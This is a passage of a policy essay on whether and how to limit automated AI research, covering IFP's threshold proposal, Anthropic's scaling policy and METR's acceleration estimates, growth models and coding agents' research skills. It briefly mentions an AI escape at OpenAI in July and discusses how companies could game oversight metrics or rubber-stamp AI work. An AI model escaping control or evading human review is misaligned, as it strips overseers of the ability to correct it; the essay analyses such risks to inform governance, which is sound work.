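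The second step is to set thresholds for those activities in advance. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines with advice from American and foreign AI companies, chip makers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and identify which lines of research are safer.

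In the third step, a company that crosses a threshold moves computing power and staff to deployment, safety work or resilience (preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents). IFP's examples of resilience include using AI to find and patch security holes in widely used software, and setting up an early-warning system for new pathogens. The guidelines would include plans for moving the researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. They would also need to specify that deployment means running inference for customers, because a company's own research agents run on inference too.

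Much of the disagreement about slowing down comes from different forecasts, and IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would help people who disagree to compromise. Someone who thinks automated research will never cause a dramatic acceleration gives up little by accepting a threshold they expect nobody to reach. Thresholds could also rise as defences improve. IFP thinks research under these limits might still be much faster than today's. The aim would be to prevent, for example, daily jumps in hacking ability like the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

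However, the design doesn't require a reallocation after a breach. IFP writes that a breach would trigger consideration of one, and that nobody needs to follow the guidelines to the letter. It also doesn't propose any numbers. This is sensible as a planning exercise for one government, and IFP doesn't claim that today's automation already justifies intervening. But it would give a rival government little reassurance, because crossing the threshold would only lead to a discussion.

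### What a threshold could measure

IFP lists dozens of figures that companies could usefully disclose about automated research. Four kinds of quantity seem the most plausible bases for a threshold.

| Quantity | What an inspector would count | Who has the data | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks done without people | Tasks finished with no human contribution, out of all research tasks | The company | Add a token human step to each task |
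| Share of compute spent on AI-designed experiments | Chip-hours for experiments that AI designed, out of all experiments | The company; a cloud provider may see the total | Credit a person with the design |
| Speed of capability growth | Gains on a set of tests, compared with an earlier period | Anyone for released models, the company for internal ones | Choose a flattering baseline, or test late |
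| Level of human review | How often people check or correct the work, by type of task | The company | Approve work without reading it |

The share of research tasks done by AI is the most direct measure, but research doesn't divide naturally into tasks. A company could count "improve the training code" as one task or as four hundred. The figures people cite measure something narrower, such as the 80% of Anthropic's code that Willison attributes to the company's own coding tool, and writing code is only part of research. The measure also needs to be most precise at high levels of automation, where precision is hardest to get. By Amdahl's law, research could go at most 20 times faster if 95% of it were automated and at most 50 times faster if 98% were, so an error of three percentage points would put the maximum speed off by a factor of 2.5.

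Compute is easier to measure than tasks, but it can be unclear whether a person or an AI designed an experiment. If a researcher writes one sentence and an agent turns it into a thousand experiments, either could be considered the designer. A company could also lower the AI share of its compute by running larger experiments designed by people. And some automated research needs very little compute. A thousand projects like Anthropic's in April, at about $18,000 each, would cost about $18 million, less than 0.4% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. A cap on all internal research compute, which felipecalerof favours, would avoid disputes over who designed an experiment, but it would also restrict research by people.

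Measuring how fast capabilities grow avoids having to work out how much of the research AI did. If research agents secretly doubled the rate of progress, the increase should eventually appear in the results. But more chips, more staff or a clever human idea could produce the same results, and the estimates are imprecise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the recent growth in Anthropic's scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be faster or slower without anyone knowing.

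The amount of human review matters most for keeping control, and the word "approval" in the Beijing red line was an attempt to require it. But the number of approvals is a poor measure of their quality. If agents submit 500 changes a day to a reviewer who works for eight hours, each change gets less than a minute. A rule could require a minimum time per change, or occasional planted errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Planted errors seem more promising, because a reviewer could meet the time requirement by leaving a window open while doing something else, but would then miss the errors.

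The companies hold most of the data on all four quantities. American federal and state laws require them to publish almost none of it, according to IFP, and neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July escape. IFP recommends that companies publish the data voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents and similar matters. That is a reasonable start, but a company could stop publishing a voluntary figure just as it approached a threshold.

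The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, attempts a legal definition. It would require reports about internal models, including any that have shown "when unprompted" that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, the phrase would leave out the ordinary case, in which a researcher tells an agent what to investigate.

The best threshold would probably combine capability growth with a measure of review, because a company would be tempted to manipulate either number if it were used alone. Capability growth can serve as a warning, especially if outsiders can test internal models, because a company can't hide it by relabelling who did the work. It can't be the whole rule, since researchers can't choose the results of their experiments. They could, however, obey a rule about review, with planted errors used to check it.

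### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already has a threshold for automated research, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

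A company could speed up its algorithmic research a great deal before reaching a limit set at double the normal rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years' growth, about 81-fold, into one year. If the company's compute still only tripled, its algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

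If applied to rival companies, the threshold would also treat them unequally, because each would measure itself against its own past growth. A company whose effective compute normally grows fourfold a year would reach the threshold at 16-fold growth, while one that normally grows ninefold would not reach it until 81-fold. A new company might have no record from before automation to use as a baseline.

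The threshold was hard to apply even with full access to the data. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it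 had not. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, but a company's public wording can depend on it.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows how Anthropic changed its position over three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the statement about Mythos 5.2 concerns a single model, while the declaration concerns the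 company's direction.

Anthropic was right to include expectations. Much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and by the time test scores confirm an acceleration, the research behind it is over. A threshold that required observed growth would therefore apply too late, as would a ban on superintelligence itself. However, outsiders can at least try to check an observation, but they cannot check a forecast without seeing its basis, and Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models.

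This time the company's forecast led it to declare the threshold met. A less candid company with the same freedom could forecast slow progress every quarter and never declare the threshold met. If rivals used such a threshold, each would need to let trusted inspectors see its forecasts, or they would all need to agree on a fixed method of forecasting from data that inspectors could audit.

Meeting the threshold has no effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. The company's own plan is to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for trouble, assess alignment systematically, test its safeguards better, and have its risk reports reviewed externally. These measures would make automated research safer and easier to inspect, and a treaty might well include similar logging. Anthropic recommends stricter conditions for the whole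 industry, including protection against the strongest state-backed thieves and a strong argument that a developer's models have no dangerous goals. But it will not promise to meet these conditions itself unless it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

Until February 2026, a stricter version of the policy committed Anthropic to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, Semafor reported. Anthropic dropped the pledge partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had a comparable pledge to pause development at its highest risk level. After the July escape, according to Nolan, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have reached that level, and the company did not confirm whether it had.

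## How far limiting automated research would slow AI progress

Even a well-drafted threshold for automated research would achieve little if AI progress came mostly from other sources. Models improve because companies buy more chips, hire more people and find better methods, and AI agents mainly help with finding better methods. A limit on automated research would remove only the agents' contribution, so its value depends on how large that contribution is now and whether it will grow.

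### When research by AI speeds itself up

Economists who study growth describe research with a short formula that also suits AI:

g = k × L^a × C^(1−a) ÷ A^b

A is the efficiency of a company's algorithms, or how much capability they produce from a given amount of computing power, and g is the growth rate of A. L is research labour, and C is the computing power available for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If b is 0, they never get harder, and if b is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The constant k only fixes the units.

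While people do the research, labour (L) grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, L also rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A), because doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If the stock of chips stays fixed, g is proportional to A^(a−b), so growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows if b is larger.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a value of 0.55 for a, taken from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If the first doubling of A after full automation takes three months and b is 0.35, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The second doubling then takes 2.6 months, the tenth takes less than one month, and all ten, a roughly thousandfold gain, take about 17 months. If b is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes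 15% longer than the one before. The tenth then takes more than ten months, and all ten take five years, compared with two and a half at a constant pace. When b is 0.35, the formula predicts infinite efficiency within two years, which is impossible, so something outside the formula would have to stop the growth.

Past progress gives a rough idea of b. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that hiring and growing compute used to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas well enough to keep progress steady. Suppose that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while experiment compute also tripled. If research staff grew by 25% a year, b would have to be about 0.56, almost exactly on the boundary between fully automated research speeding up and slowing down. It would speed up if staff growth were 10%, which gives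 a b of 0.50, and slow down if staff growth were 50%, which gives 0.65. The outcome depends on small differences in numbers that outsiders mostly don't have, so nobody should be very confident in either direction.

### Work that AI cannot do, and chips it does not have

The feedback also depends on AI being able to take over all of the labour. If it can take over only 80%, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to five times (1 ÷ 0.2), even if the AI works instantly. If AI does its part ten times faster, research speeds up about 3.6 times.

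The gain in overall progress is smaller still. With the exponent a at 0.55, five times the labour makes algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast (5^0.55). If better algorithms and larger training runs normally each contribute half of AI progress, and training runs grow no faster than before, overall progress is about 1.7 times as fast.

Some evidence suggests that the work AI can't do limits progress less than this. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a company where half the work is coding. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, no improvement in coding tools could more than double the company's useful code. But by mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Either they found ways to replace other work with code, for instance by building five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which was best, or much of the extra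 code adds little, and probably both are true.

Computing power is a more serious constraint, and researchers disagree about how much it would limit progress. Ten times as many researchers with the same chips have a tenth of the chips each. If the only way to learn whether an idea works in a very large model is to train one, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. But good researchers can learn more from small experiments, abandon failing runs early and write code that gets more out of each chip. For similar reasons, Davidson argued in 2025 that compute was unlikely to block a software-driven intelligence explosion until its later stages.

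The formula above somewhat favours Davidson's view, because in it more labour always helps. With a set to 0.55, a hundred times the labour and the same chips make algorithms improve about 12.6 times as fast. Economists also use a version in which labour and compute are poor substitutes. With the same weights and an elasticity of substitution (how easily one input replaces the other) of 0.5, the same increase in labour makes algorithms improve only 2.2 times as fast, and adding even more labour would barely raise that figure.

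In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour could replace compute in AI research. In their basic model, it could do so easily. When they accounted for frontier experiments growing along with the models, the two became strong complements, so neither was much use without the other. The same data can therefore support either view, depending on the model used. If the second model is right, a shortage of chips would hold back automated research anyway, and a limit on it would prevent less than its supporters hope.

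### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct measurement so far. Its evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

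METR estimated that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

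This last finding means that the acceleration came from people working with agents, so a rule that applied only to fully automated research would not have prevented any of it.

Doubling overall progress without extra compute means improving algorithms three times as fast, as in Anthropic's own example. Cotra treats labour and compute as equally important in finding better algorithms, which means squaring the three, and estimates that labour would have to speed up about four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. Greenblatt's weights give 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be around tenfold. A 7.4-fold gain would require automating at least 86% of research labour, by the same arithmetic that gave the fivefold ceiling.

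Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to this calculation. The agreement is limited evidence, though. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* warns that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and recommends surveying employees who understand exactly what the reported number is meant to measure.

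A bigger weakness of METR's estimate is that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting 80% of the growth in test scores to AI, although the growth itself is public, at least in outline. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too. The tests are also becoming less useful for measuring progress as Anthropic's models approach the top scores on more of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models.

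### Other explanations for the acceleration

On the public Epoch index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't roughly double until late 2025. Each company had a single jump of about the same size, so the two jumps don't add up to a fourfold speedup across the industry. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's jump may simply have come from catching up with large-scale reasoning training.

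This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. If those developers had already sped up in 2024, their faster progress is part of the baseline. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% refers to the pace a year later. So reasoning training could have started the acceleration, and AI agents could be sustaining it now that the easy gains from the new method are gone.

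Unreleased models make the simplest version of the catch-up story less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, but argues that the internal models METR saw rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written about the earlier Mythos Preview, suggests that an unusually large model could have caused that jump and that progress might slow again afterwards. METR's finding on training compute and the continued faster pace both count against this.

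Data from the next year should distinguish these explanations better than arguing about the past year. A single change in training methods would make the trend line steeper but leave it straight, whereas feedback from automated research should keep bending it upwards.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes less of it to AI. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to give them more chips for testing. Once this extra research compute is included, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. (METR's finding concerned training compute, and most research compute goes to experiments.) Tadepalli concludes that rules should restrict the compute used for research. This is reasonable, but the 50% figure understates how much limiting the agents would slow progress. Anthropic had a reason to buy the extra chips because the agents had produced more to test, so those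 chips would be worth less without the agents.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which it attributed to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch notes that, according to the model's documentation, the model reached neither of the company's warning levels for automated AI research. FutureSearch estimates a probability of about 31% that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of these levels before the end of 2027.

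A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far weaker than a system that builds its successor alone. Kavukcuoglu also made the remark in an interview and gave no measurement to support it.

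Both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour to stay on its historical trend, and AI may be supplying the extra labour. Progress would then look steady even though it depended heavily on AI, and a limit on automated research would push the company below that trend.

The two companies' figures are also hard to compare because each company used its own index and judged its own history, and only Anthropic had its numbers reviewed by outsiders with access to internal data. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or the METR estimate may mostly reflect a late change in training. Google DeepMind's result at least shows that using AI to write most of a company's code does not by itself produce a visible jump in its models.

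### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its predictions within days of METR's report. The milestone it forecasts most closely is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

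They first worked out how much of the doubling was due to AI. Using METR's figure of 80%, AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. They then compared several ways of projecting progress.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line projection of "research taste", or judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
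| Projection of how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model, assuming the feedback takes off | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume no further speed-up from automation. Comparing the first with the last suggests that feedback from automation brings the milestone forward by five to seven months, though part of that difference arises because the full model usually starts from a more skilled AI. On these figures, most of the progress needed to reach the milestone comes from AI continuing to improve at its recent rate.

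The methods agree partly because several of them use the same few measurements at Anthropic. If METR's 80% is wrong, the 1.7 figure is wrong too, and the last row loses its basis. The group's forecasting record is also a reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. They have since tried to explain the discrepancy but reached no strong conclusion. A model that was so far off after three months could easily be wrong again, in either direction, though ignoring METR's evidence would hardly be better.

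### How much delay a limit would buy

Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which effective compute grows ninefold, gives a baseline for estimating roughly how much a limit would slow progress. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes a little over three years. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence, but the proportional slowdown is the same for a larger or smaller target. The table assumes that a limit removes everything AI adds to the pace of progress.

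| How much AI speeds up overall progress | Thousandfold gain without a limit | With a limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times | 7.5 months | 38 months | 30 months |
| 1.7 times | 22 months | 38 months | 16 months |
| Not at all | 38 months | 38 months | None |

If the acceleration is large, a limit could give governments years instead of months to respond. If it matches the AI Futures Project's estimate for today, a limit would lengthen the wait by about 70%, from just under two years to a little over three, which would not fundamentally change the situation. If AI adds nothing, as in the last row, a limit would impose the full burden of inspection without causing any delay. But a company whose AI offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas would still slow down under a limit, and Google DeepMind might be such a company.

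Actual delays would probably be shorter than the table implies. A limit on fully automated research would still let people work with agents, which is how Anthropic reached its present pace. Companies could also spend more on chips. In Greenblatt's model, a company that lost a fivefold gain in labour would need about seven times the research compute to make up for it. It couldn't buy that much at once, but it could over several years. The table also leaves out compounding, which would make the delays longer. If fully automated research falls on the fast side of the boundary, its speed-up would grow beyond fivefold, and a limit imposed before the feedback started would prevent much more of that growth than a later one.

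Limiting automated research would not put a ceiling on AI. Ordinary scaling with human researchers would still deliver the thousandfold gain in about three years, and larger training runs alone would deliver it in a little over six if the supply of chips kept tripling every year. Scaling might run out of data or money first, or superintelligence might need an idea that people are slow to find. But the forecast's straight-line projection reaches a superhuman AI researcher eight to ten months after November 2026, without any further acceleration. If a limit halved the current pace of progress, the projection would reach that point between March and July 2028.

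A company could therefore obey a limit on automated research and still build a model able to do all the research the limit forbids. From then on, the limit could only stop the company from using the model for that research. It would also matter most at that point, because the feedback from automated research could then run at full strength. A government that wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether, and not only a sudden leap towards it, would have to restrict computing power as well.

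## Whether commercial coding agents can be separated from automated AI research

Commercial coding agents already have many of the skills that automated AI research needs. These agents are models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. Customers use them to fix bugs and build applications, but AI research also consists largely of writing and running software. If the product and the dangerous capability are the same, a limit would have to either take the product off the market or leave the capability in place and control what people do with it.

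### What coding agents already do

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next). Its models now do most of the engineering. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that the company adopted. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of it.

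Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds at tasks its own staff set. On the most open-ended ones, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that was causing the crashes, which would normally take two or three days. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the 76% may be too high. But the example shows how close commercial coding is to AI research, because fixing an online shop's crashing servers takes much the same skill.

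A test that Anthropic repeats for every new model is closer to research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison with people is more useful and shows a model far ahead of them at a task with a fixed goal. Banks and game studios also pay for slow programs to be made faster, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove the skill for AI training code only.

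Agents are much weaker when the goal is an open question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a trial in which agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' own authors graded the output and rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the same team fairly points out that the more impressive results elsewhere mostly come from narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

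At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That figure doesn't measure how much each person did, so a one-line instruction and a week of careful design might both count.

### Research judgment

Researchers call the missing skill research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to take over engineering more easily than idea generation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) summed up the early evidence from a new test of innovation as "No".

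AI models now have part of this judgment, though. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested it separately from programming by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test described experiments in words and never wrote or saw any code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. The eight problems ranged from choosing training data to making a model resist malicious prompts, and each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time. They also paid 24 human experts to direct the same coding agent under the same limits, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with less than half the computing (an estimated factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

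*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar result for safety research. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). For up to 48 hours, each team repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and checked the score. Separately, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and they submitted ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

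This comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The same work includes a more telling comparison. After people had decided what to measure, agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas brought no detectable improvement.

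Models do worse when they have to judge an idea without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, and scored the models by how often they agreed with experienced researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt strongly about them. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

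Nobody carried out the proposals in this test, so a model could have been right where its judgment differed from the researchers'. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. But other tests gave similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers pursued, and expert reviewers found the AI proposals furthest behind on their chances of success. According to *rTaste* (2026), agents are also worse at judging their own proposals, and a team of agents proposes no better experiments on average than a single agent.

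Models are also weak at judging finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and office work and graded the output by hand. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on every task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

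| Step in AI research | Whether a coding agent on sale already does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Seldom well; people chose the problem wherever agents did best |
| Designing experiments on a set question | Yes, at about expert level when results come back quickly |
| Writing the code | Yes |
| Running the experiments | Yes |
| Judging the results | Yes if there is a score to read, unreliably if not |

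Commercial coding and automated AI research require skills that overlap almost completely in engineering, and a good deal in designing experiments. They differ in choosing what to investigate and judging whether an answer is any good. In Anthropic's April 2026 safety project, where agents scored 97% and two researchers scored 23%, people's only meaningful role was setting the direction.

### Drawing the line at judgment

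A rule could let agents do the engineering in AI research but require people to choose the questions and evaluate the answers. Companies could still sell coding agents, and people would still decide the aims of AI research. But the models' judgment is improving too fast for this division of work to last.

On *TasteVal*, the computing advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Anthropic also found improvement when it tested models on 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A second model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal higher 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the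 best model of April 2026.

Both results should be discounted somewhat. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choices only about 20% of the time. If half of researchers' decisions were like these and half were like those in the original exercise, a model would do better about 42% of the time. In *TasteVal*, models are reaching the experts' results much sooner, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, easily checked feedback, which is where AI has improved most.

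The line would also allow most of the work that a limit is meant to slow. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, uses Carlsmith's phrase "number-go-up tasks" for work with an easily checked numerical result, and argues that people can delegate it to AI while they decide which numbers are worth raising. A dozen researchers could pick the targets for ten thousand agents, and each would still exercise the judgment the rule required. Anthropic says that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never acquired good research taste.

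A ban on models with research taste would also create a commercial problem, because customers will want agents with judgment. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies in political economy than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A drug company would pay for a model that could do both. If research taste is a general skill, the ban would take away some of the most valuable products AI could offer, and if agreements last for years, negotiators should expect those losses to begin during the first one. Requiring people to choose the questions may still be worthwhile for now, since it has few drawbacks, but it is a poor basis for a lasting treaty.

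### Training models that code but cannot do AI research

Separating coding agents from AI research during training would be the most thorough approach, because nobody would have to monitor how customers used the finished model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could support an agreement, including preventing the development of models capable of AI research. The difficulty is finding something that AI research needs and ordinary programming does not, so that developers can leave it out of training.

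One suggestion is to cap code at 5% of a model's training data. Research agents depend on code, and inspectors could check the share at least roughly by counting. But 5% of a large dataset is still a lot of code. A model trained on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1-405B, could be trained on 800 billion tokens of code. A developer that wanted 2 trillion tokens of code could comply by enlarging the dataset to 40 trillion tokens, which would take two and a half times as much computing for a model of the same size.

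Models also learn to program after this stage, by attempting tasks and being rewarded when their code passes tests. The model writes this code, so a cap on collected text would not cover it. A cap that did cover it would hurt coding products, because this training helps make agents dependable.

The cap might even make the product worse while failing to restrain automated research. In *TasteVal*, the model in charge of the research wrote no code. A company could copy this arrangement by training a new model mostly on prose, including scientific papers, and having it direct a coding agent already on sale. Nobody knows how well that would work, because the models in the test were presumably all trained on plenty of code. But the cap would certainly affect customers who wanted a better coding agent.

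Defenders of the restriction could answer that it need only apply to the largest new training runs, and that customers could keep their current coding agents. But this would also leave today's research agents in use and hold back every later coding tool.

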